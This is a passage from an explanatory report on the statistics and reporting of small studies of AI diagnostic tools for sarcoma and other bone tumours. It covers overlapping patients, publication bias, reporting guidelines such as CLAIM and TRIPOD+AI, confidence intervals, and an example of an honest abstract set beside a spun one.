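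The weighting also changed the average AUC for classical machine learning, from 0.86 unweighted to 0.75 weighted. One Danish survival study of 4,264 patients, all with cancer, supplied 39% of the cases in that group of 17 studies (derived), so it may account for much of the difference.

### Patients who count more than once

A pooled analysis assumes that each study has its own patients. Four of the studies in Qiao and colleagues' list each have 1,144 tissue images, 608 malignant and 536 not, so they almost certainly used the same images, yet together they add 4,576 cases to the total. One of the four lists the 536 as benign and the other three list them as healthy. If a meta-analysis treated these four studies as independent, their combined standard error would be half as large as it should be. Two South Korean X-ray studies both have 134 malignant tumours, which suggests another overlap.

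Li, Dong and Yuan deliberately included studies that shared a dataset. The 31 papers they included have 382,371 "patients", about seven times as many as the 70 studies in the later review. Some of these "patients" are probably images. Qiao and colleagues warn of "pseudo-large" samples, in which researchers cut a few patients' scans or tissue slides into many pieces and count each piece.

Overlap between studies is harder to spot when their numbers differ. Much of the team behind the 2022 Munich model published another X-ray model a year earlier, with 934 patients. Zhang, Kang and Li give its sensitivity as 62.9% and its specificity as 88.2%, which fit 22 of 35 malignant and 67 of 76 benign tumours (derived). The 2022 model had a higher sensitivity (90%) and a lower specificity (68%), as would be expected from a lower threshold for calling a tumour malignant. Both models were probably trained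 on many of the same Munich patients, so they are closer to one tool at two thresholds than to two independent pieces of evidence.

### Studies that stay unpublished

If ten teams each test a tool with a true sensitivity of 75% on 20 tumours, the chance that at least one of them reports 90% or more is 62%. If journals publish only that team's result, a meta-analysis will reproduce it. Less extreme selection also biases the pooled result. Suppose many teams run this test, and journals publish every study that finds at least 16 of the 20 tumours but only a quarter of the studies that find fewer. The published studies would then average 80%. Pooling 30 of them, with 600 tumours in total, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 83%, which excludes the true value. Adding more studies selected in this way would narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

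To look for missing studies, Li, Dong and Yuan used a method named after the statistician Jonathan Deeks. It plots each study's diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a flag among patients with the condition divided by the odds among those without it. The other axis depends on the study's effective size,

4 × n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients with and without the condition. The Freiburg test, with 31 and 65, has an effective size of 84. If small studies have systematically higher odds ratios, some small studies with poor results may be missing.

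Li, Dong and Yuan take a p-value above 0.05 to mean there is no publication bias. With a few dozen studies that differ widely for other reasons, the test often misses real bias, so a high p-value is weak evidence that there is none. In the example of 20 tumours per study, the test could not detect bias if every study also had the same number of benign tumours, because all the studies would have the same effective size and there would be no trend with size to find.

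### Pooling the cartilage studies

In late November 2026, the news report *Radiomics Shows Promise in Distinguishing Bone Tumours* (Bradbury, 2026) covered a review of radiomics for cartilage tumours. According to the report, radiomics may help separate benign cartilage tumours from atypical cartilaginous tumours (ACTs) and chondrosarcomas, but needs further validation.

That caution is justified, because the cartilage studies would be hard to pool. In Graz the diagnosis was based on the MRI scan itself, while Mendi and colleagues in Ankara used tissue from surgery.

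The studies also differ in which tumour the model had to find. In Graz and Ankara it was the ACT, whereas Miwa and colleagues describe an X-ray radiomics model for 150 patients that treated ACTs as the low-risk group and separated them from high-grade chondrosarcomas. On outside patients its sensitivity was 89% and its specificity 67%. Together with the reported accuracy of 80%, these figures fit 8 of 9 and 4 of 6 patients, or 16 of 18 and 8 of 12 (derived), so the outside group was probably small. Averaging the three models' sensitivities would combine detection rates for different tumours.

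### Sharing patient data

A meta-analysis can correct for differences in definitions or thresholds only if it has each patient's score and diagnosis. Levis and colleagues needed such data to apply one cut-off to all their studies of the depression questionnaire. In bone tumours, the 93 giant cell tumours could be moved from one group to the other only because the collection records each tumour's type. Individual data would also let researchers remove duplicate patients and combine the few Ewing sarcomas from each hospital.

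Sarcoma researchers rarely share their data. Spaanderman and colleagues reviewed 325 studies, of which 93 used scans from several centres. Only five of the 325 made their data available, 82 offered it on request, and the other 238 offered none or did not mention sharing. The reviewers list only two open collections, one with 51 Canadian patients and the other with 564 Dutch patients.

Public collections let researchers test a model on images from hospitals they have no connection with. Li and colleagues tested theirs on one such collection, BTXRD, and it performed worse than on images from their own hospital. But 40% of the tumours in BTXRD are osteochondromas, which are benign outgrowths of bone, and none are spinal. Adding more images of the same kind would not fill that gap. A public test set also becomes less useful over time, because once many teams have tried models on it and published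 the best, a high score partly reflects selection.

### Testing across hospitals without moving scans

Qiao and colleagues recommend federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging scans, but they offer no evidence that it works for bone tumours. Federated testing is simpler because each hospital only runs a finished model on its own patients. It then sends back the four counts of the two-by-two table, which are enough to calculate sensitivity and specificity. Calculating an AUC takes slightly more data, such as the number of patients with and without cancer in each band of scores.

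Kelly and colleagues' silent run of a mammography system exposed a badly set threshold before it affected any woman, which is evidence that local testing is worthwhile.

Testing at several centres could greatly shorten studies of rare tumours. If all five English specialist centres tested the AI on every patient's X-ray, they would need about three months (derived) to reach the 138 tumours required to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. One centre with a fifth of the patients would need 14 months.

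### Adding up validations over time

Researchers can also keep a model fixed and add each new hospital's results to the earlier ones. For the Rotterdam lipoma model, the Wilson interval for sensitivity narrows from 64–83% after the American test to 68–81% when the British results are added. Adding the 23 prospective tumours barely changes it.

A simple running total of specificity would be misleading. It would rise from 57% after the first group to 75% after the second and 78% after the third (derived) because the American lipomas, which were harder, were tested first. The random-effects model avoids this by keeping the hospitals separate, though three hospitals give only a rough estimate of the variation between them.

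Researchers who add validation patients over time need to decide in advance when to stop, because stopping as soon as the total looks good tends to overstate accuracy. Developers also often retrain a model when new patients arrive. The earlier results then apply only to the old version, and the new version needs its own test patients.

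## How to report a small study honestly

Most papers on AI tools for bone and soft-tissue tumours leave out information readers need to judge a small test. Spaanderman and colleagues compared the 325 studies in their review with a checklist for research on imaging AI. Researchers explained how they chose the number of test patients in only 4% of the papers (about 13), and about 22% of the papers had external test data. On average, a paper covered 28.9 of the checklist's 53 items.

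### Scoring 325 studies

The checklist expands CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, which the Radiological Society of North America endorses. The reviewers split three of its 44 items into 12 more specific ones and gave each paper one point for every item it covered. Scores ranged from 4 to 48. The reviewers also scored the papers on FUTURE-AI, a 30-item guideline on whether a tool is trustworthy and ready for use, and the average score was 5.1.

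| Item | Share of papers that covered it |
|---|---|
| Relevant performance measures | over 85% |
| Test on external data | 21.5% |
| Analysis of wrongly classified cases | under 20% |
| Hypothesis stated at the design stage | 13.8% |
| Where to find the full protocol | 12.3% |
| Handling of missing data | 8.2% |
| Test sample size and how researchers chose it | 4% |
| Registration of the study | 2.8% |

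The three reviewers first scored the same papers, 30 of which stayed in the review, to check that they scored alike. Their agreement on CLAIM, measured by kappa, was 0.58. They discussed their differences, scored the same papers again several weeks later and reached 0.80. One reviewer then scored each remaining paper, asking the others when in doubt. Agreement on the other 295 papers may have been lower, because the 0.80 comes from papers all three had already discussed.

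The total score is harder to interpret than the individual items. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) write in the latest update, *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, that CLAIM is not meant as a scoring system. They also chose not to extend it to radiomics, yet 221 of the 325 studies trained models on hand-crafted image features. Every item counts equally, so naming the type of AI in the title adds as much to the score as justifying the number of patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of dental studies, reports an average CLAIM score of 73%, much higher than for the tumour studies. But only one of the dental studies justified its sample size, and none had external validation.

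A high score also does not mean that a paper's numbers are consistent, because reviewers award a point for reporting a result without requiring the numbers to agree. The 20 studies in Spaanderman and colleagues' performance table averaged 40.4 out of 53. They include the four studies, by Peeken, Guo, Chen, Foreman and their colleagues, whose ratios or intervals do not fit the number of patients.

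The same table gives a rough idea of how often the better studies report uncertainty. It lists a sensitivity for 14 of the 20 studies, but a confidence interval for only five of those sensitivities. Some of the other papers may contain intervals that the reviewers did not copy.

### One paper in 221 with confidence intervals

Computer scientists who develop imaging methods report uncertainty even less often. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, screened all 730 papers from the MICCAI 2023 conference and found 221 on segmentation. Only one of the 221 gave confidence intervals, and 54.8% gave no measure of variability.

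About 47 papers gave a standard deviation, but 29 of them did not explain how it was calculated (both counts are derived). Readers of those 29 cannot tell whether the standard deviation describes variation across images or across training runs, as it seems to in the lipoma study by Foreman and colleagues. MICCAI's own reproducibility checklist already included error bars in 2021, so a checklist alone had changed little.

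The team then estimated the missing intervals by fitting a curve to 189 results from an earlier competition. The curve uses a method's average Dice score to predict how much its scores vary between images. For an average of 0.90, the published formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.08. With 62 images, the median test set size, the 95% interval would then run from about 0.88 to 0.92. The researchers checked the curve against 56 other competitions, and the predicted intervals were usually close to the real ones.

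The researchers could estimate a confidence interval for 77 papers. The typical interval was 0.03 wide, three times the typical gap between the best method and the runner-up. In 65% of the papers, the runner-up's average fell inside the best method's interval. The two methods may still differ in these papers, because both outlined the same images and a paired comparison can detect a smaller difference. The researchers make a similar point and treat the comparison of methods as a separate question.

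The audit is also limited to segmentation papers from one conference in one year. The figure of one paper in 221 is a direct count, but the interval widths depend on the fitted curve. Reporting may be stricter in journals that publish tumour studies, as the five sensitivities with intervals suggest.

### What the guidelines ask for

Researchers and regulators have published several sets of guidance since 2024. TRIPOD+AI, from April 2024, covers models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome, and *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) explains each item. The CLAIM update appeared in July 2024, after 72 specialists completed a two-round survey about its contents. The FDA, the US regulator, issued draft guidance in January 2025 for companies that want to sell AI-enabled devices. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, March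 2025) provides questions for judging a model that someone else has developed or tested.

| Guidance | On the number of patients | On uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | "Describe the size of the testing set and how it was determined" | Measures such as 95% confidence intervals, from a bootstrap if direct calculation is impossible |
| TRIPOD+AI | "justify that the study size was sufficient to answer the research question" | "Report model performance estimates with confidence intervals", including for key subgroups |
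| PROBAST+AI | "Was there evidence that the sample size was reasonable?" | Imprecision is a separate problem from bias |
| FDA draft | Sample sizes of the development and validation data, in the labelling | "All performance estimates should be provided with confidence intervals" |

The newest guideline is STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published in September 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It applies to diagnostic accuracy studies, which include most of the tumour studies described so far. One reason for developing it, given in the 2021 plan *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, was that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared without any guideline specific to AI.

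Several of these items would have caught problems in the tumour studies. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers report the number of patients and events in each analysis, particularly when data are missing. Readers of Foreman and colleagues' study would then have known whether the test set had 50 patients or 26. CLAIM includes a table of predicted against actual categories, so readers don't have to work out the four counts themselves. One PROBAST+AI question is whether researchers assessed the outcome without using the model's input data. For the Graz cartilage study the answer is no, because the diagnosis and the model's input both came from the MRI scan.

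Moons and colleagues separate bias, a systematic error in the estimate, from imprecision, the wide interval that comes from a small test. The retroperitoneal study had only 13 leiomyosarcomas, so its estimate of sensitivity would be imprecise even without any bias. A large study can be precise but biased. Moons and colleagues still count sample size among the questions that decide the bias rating, although a "no" to one question does not automatically mean a high risk.

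The FDA's document is a draft, and its recommendations are non-binding. Besides confidence intervals, it recommends reporting the four counts, the performance criteria the company set in advance, and results at different thresholds. Its examples of limitations to report include a training set with only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. André and colleagues go further and describe confidence intervals as an FDA requirement for companies. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, so the draft's wording may still change.

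### What the guidelines leave open

None of the requirements in the table sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum width for its confidence interval. A company could meet the FDA's recommendation on performance criteria with a sensitivity target of 60% or 95%. This is reasonable for guidance that covers every disease, because the right minimum depends on the decision and on the harm of a missed case. But a paper can meet every requirement without showing whether its result is good enough for clinical use.

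One CLAIM item on uncertainty accepts a "standard deviation and/or confidence intervals", so researchers could meet it by reporting how much the AUC varied between training runs, without measuring the uncertainty from having few patients. Neither CLAIM nor TRIPOD+AI has a separate item for naming the method used to calculate the intervals, though naming it matters in small studies. André and colleagues found that reliable intervals need anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and the task.

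CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI both call for an explanation of how researchers chose the final model, and TRIPOD+AI also calls for the reasons behind a threshold. Neither plainly requires researchers to report the test result of every model and threshold they tried, but readers need those results to judge how much of the best result is due to luck.

### Setting a minimum before the test

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can help doctors decide which patients can skip a biopsy. They plan to test it on 60 patients from one hospital, 20 with a sarcoma and 40 with a benign lesion. Before looking at any results, they need to write down the decision the model would inform, the clinic where it would be used and the lowest sensitivity acceptable there.

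They can calculate that minimum from how many biopsies doctors would do to find one sarcoma. If the limit is 50 biopsies, the threshold probability is 2%, so the model does better than a biopsy for everyone only if fewer than 2% of the patients it clears have a sarcoma. The cleared patients are a mix of missed sarcomas and correctly cleared benign lesions. With t for the threshold probability and π for the prevalence, the lowest acceptable sensitivity is

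minimum sensitivity = 1 − specificity × [t/(1 − t)] × [(1 − π)/π]

If 6% of a clinic's patients have a sarcoma and the model's specificity is 75%, then at a threshold probability of 2% the model needs a sensitivity of at least 76% (1 − 0.75 × 0.0204 × 15.7) to have a higher net benefit than treating every patient as positive.

| Most biopsies per sarcoma found | Threshold probability | Minimum sensitivity |
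|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 88% |
| 50 | 2% | 76% |
| 33 | 3% | 64% |

The minimum sensitivity depends heavily on the doctors' preference, so researchers who set the minimum after the test can almost always find a value that their model meets. It also depends on the assumed specificity, rising to 81% if that is only 60%. A clinic whose radiologists already clear many patients on sight would need a higher minimum, because the model would have to improve on the radiologists' decisions rather than on a biopsy for everyone.

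The planned test on 20 sarcomas would probably fail to show that a model with a true sensitivity of 90% is good enough. The model would have to flag at least 19 of the 20 for the lower end of its 95% Wilson interval to exceed 76%, and it has only a 39% chance of doing so. With about 60 sarcomas, the chance rises to around 80%. Researchers who cannot get 60 can still run the test, knowing beforehand that it is a pilot.

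### Reporting the result

In the test, the model flags 18 of the 20 sarcomas and correctly classifies 30 of the 40 benign lesions. The paper should report these counts, because readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity and accuracy from them.

| | Sarcoma | Benign lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Model clears | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The sensitivity is 90% (18 of 20), with a Wilson interval of 70% to 97%, and the specificity is 75%, with a Wilson interval of 60% to 86%. The researchers should name the interval method each time, because the textbook Wald interval for the same sensitivity would start at 77% and appear to meet the 76% minimum.

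The abstract and conclusion should lead with the lower end of the interval. A doctor deciding whether patients can safely skip a biopsy mainly needs to know how bad the model could be, and the lower end here, 70%, is below the minimum. The lower end also improves as a study grows, so leading with it rewards researchers for finding more patients. Readers might take the 70% for the best estimate, which would be unfair to the model, but printing the estimate straight after it avoids this. Vickers and colleagues argue that the best estimate should decide which policy a clinic adopts, and readers who agree need that number too.

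A report should give predictive values for the clinic that would use the model. In the test, where a third of the patients had a sarcoma, 64% of the patients the model flagged had one. In a clinic where 6% do, the model would flag 289 of every 1,000 patients, and 54 of them (19%) would have a sarcoma. It would clear the other 711, including six with a sarcoma. If sensitivity and specificity were both at the lower ends of their intervals, it would flag about 420 patients and miss 18 sarcomas. This case is deliberately pessimistic, because both being that low is much less likely than either alone.

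The negative predictive value at this clinic would be 99%, mainly because so few patients there have a sarcoma, so it is a poor choice for the main result. The number of missed sarcomas is easier to understand, and it is the figure doctors have to weigh against the biopsies avoided.

The report should also list everything the researchers tried. Suppose they tested five models, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, on the same 20 sarcomas. A single model would have a 21% chance of flagging 18 or more. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is 68% if they make their mistakes independently. Models trained on the same scans tend to miss the same tumours, so the real chance would lie between these figures. A reader who sees only the best result cannot allow for this. Trying several thresholds creates the same problem, so researchers should set the threshold on the training patients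 and report it with the sensitivity and specificity of any others they considered.

The paper also needs a simple baseline, such as the size of the lesion. In this example, suppose that flagging every lesion larger than 5 cm finds 16 of the 20 sarcomas and clears 28 of the 40 benign lesions. The model found three sarcomas that the size rule missed, and missed one that the rule found. Bonett and Price's interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from 12 percentage points worse for the model to 31 points better. The researchers should publish these two counts as well as the totals, since nobody else can calculate the interval without them.

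Finally, the researchers should state in numbers what the data cannot exclude, rather than only writing that "further research with larger samples is needed". The model could be missing 30 of every 100 sarcomas. If four of the 20 were leiomyosarcomas and the model found all four, its true miss rate for that type could still be as high as 53%. Sixty patients from one hospital also cannot show how much the accuracy would change at another.

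### The same result in two abstracts

An abstract can mislead without containing a false number:

> *Deep learning accurately detects sarcoma on MRI.* Sarcoma is rare, and diagnosing it requires an invasive biopsy. In 60 patients, a novel neural network had a sensitivity of 90%, a negative predictive value of 94% and an AUC of 0.88. It outperformed lesion size, which had a sensitivity of 80%. The network reliably rules out sarcoma and could spare most patients with benign lesions a biopsy.

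All the figures are correct for this test, but reporting the total of 60 patients obscures the fact that the sensitivity depends on only 20 of them. The negative predictive value was calculated in a group with an artificial mix of patients. The claim "outperformed" is based on a net difference of two sarcomas. The abstract also omits the interval for the AUC of 0.88, which is roughly 0.78 to 0.98. Nothing in the abstract supports the word "reliably".

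An honest version takes more space:

> *A neural network for detecting sarcoma on MRI: a pilot study with 20 sarcomas* tests a network meant to help doctors decide which patients can skip a biopsy. Before the test, the researchers set a minimum sensitivity of 76%, for a clinic where 6% of patients have a sarcoma and doctors would do up to 50 biopsies to find one. In 60 patients from one hospital, the network flagged 18 of 20 sarcomas (sensitivity 90%, 95% Wilson interval 70% to 97%) and cleared 30 of 40 benign lesions (specificity 75%, interval 60% to 86%). Its true sensitivity could be as low as 70%, so the test did not show that the network meets the minimum. At the estimated sensitivity and specificity, it would flag about 289 of 1,000 patients at such a clinic, including 54 with a sarcoma, and would miss six sarcomas. It would miss 18 if its sensitivity is 70%. Lesion size alone identified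 16 of the sarcomas in the test and cleared 28 of the benign lesions. The network found three sarcomas that size missed and missed one that size identified. The researchers trained three networks and chose this one, and its threshold, by cross-validation on other patients. Each test patient's scores and diagnosis are available for pooling with other studies.

The second abstract is about three times as long, and a strict word limit might force the researchers to cut it. They should keep the counts, the interval for sensitivity and the minimum, but they can move the AUC to the main text because the clinic would use only one threshold. Few readers of the second abstract would think that the network is ready for use. Collins, Moons and colleagues warn researchers against "spin", an interpretation that goes beyond the findings, and the last sentence of the first abstract is an example.

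### Would strict rules stop research on rare tumours?

Many sarcoma researchers could reasonably object that they will never have enough patients. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points takes 138 bone tumours, more than an average English specialist centre sees in a year. No single test of the cartilage, retroperitoneal or lipoma models would have met the rule of thumb of at least 100 events. If journals enforced that rule, researchers would probably move to common diseases, and patients with rare tumours would get no tools.

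The objection would be strong if CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI set a minimum number of patients, but they do not. TRIPOD+AI requires researchers who used all the available data to explain whether that was enough to answer their question. A team with 20 sarcomas can do this in two sentences, and reporting four counts and an interval takes little space. PROBAST+AI is stricter, because a reviewer would probably answer "no" to its question about sample size. That answer is a fair warning to a doctor thinking of using the model, but it does not prevent publication.

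A study of 20 sarcomas can also rule out a poor model, even though it is too small to establish a good one. If the model had flagged 11 or fewer of the 20, the whole Wilson interval would lie below 76%, and the team could drop the model or change it. A model with a true sensitivity of 50% would flag 11 or fewer in about 75% of studies this size.

Small studies can also help answer larger questions if other researchers can combine their results. Seven studies with 20 sarcomas each would together have 140, just over the 138 needed. They would also show how much the results vary between hospitals, which a single study of 140 at one centre could not. To make this possible, the teams have to test the same fixed model, use the same definition of a sarcoma and share each patient's scores and diagnosis.

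Most teams do not make this possible. Spaanderman and colleagues found that almost all of the 325 studies developed a new model instead of testing or improving an existing one. Researchers offered their data on request in 82 of the studies, but the reviewers cite a 2022 study by Gabelica and colleagues in which only 6.8% of researchers who had made such an offer supplied the data. At that rate, the 82 offers would yield about six datasets. Collins, Moons and colleagues tell researchers to state the conditions for sharing data instead of only promising it on "reasonable request".

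Pooling also works only if pilots with disappointing results get published. Registering each study before the test would let others see which results were never published, but only 2.8% of the tumour papers (nine, derived) gave a registration number.

A pilot study's conclusion should be about whether a larger test is worthwhile and how many patients it would need. CLAIM lets researchers describe their work as a feasibility study, but the label is not enough if the conclusion claims more. Joham and colleagues in Graz called their study a pilot, yet concluded that their software separates the two cartilage tumours with high accuracy. Editors and reviewers can check a conclusion in a minute by comparing the last sentence of the abstract with the lower end of the confidence interval. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a tool for scoring whole papers, which would let later reviews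 compare tumour research with other fields more fairly than a CLAIM total does.
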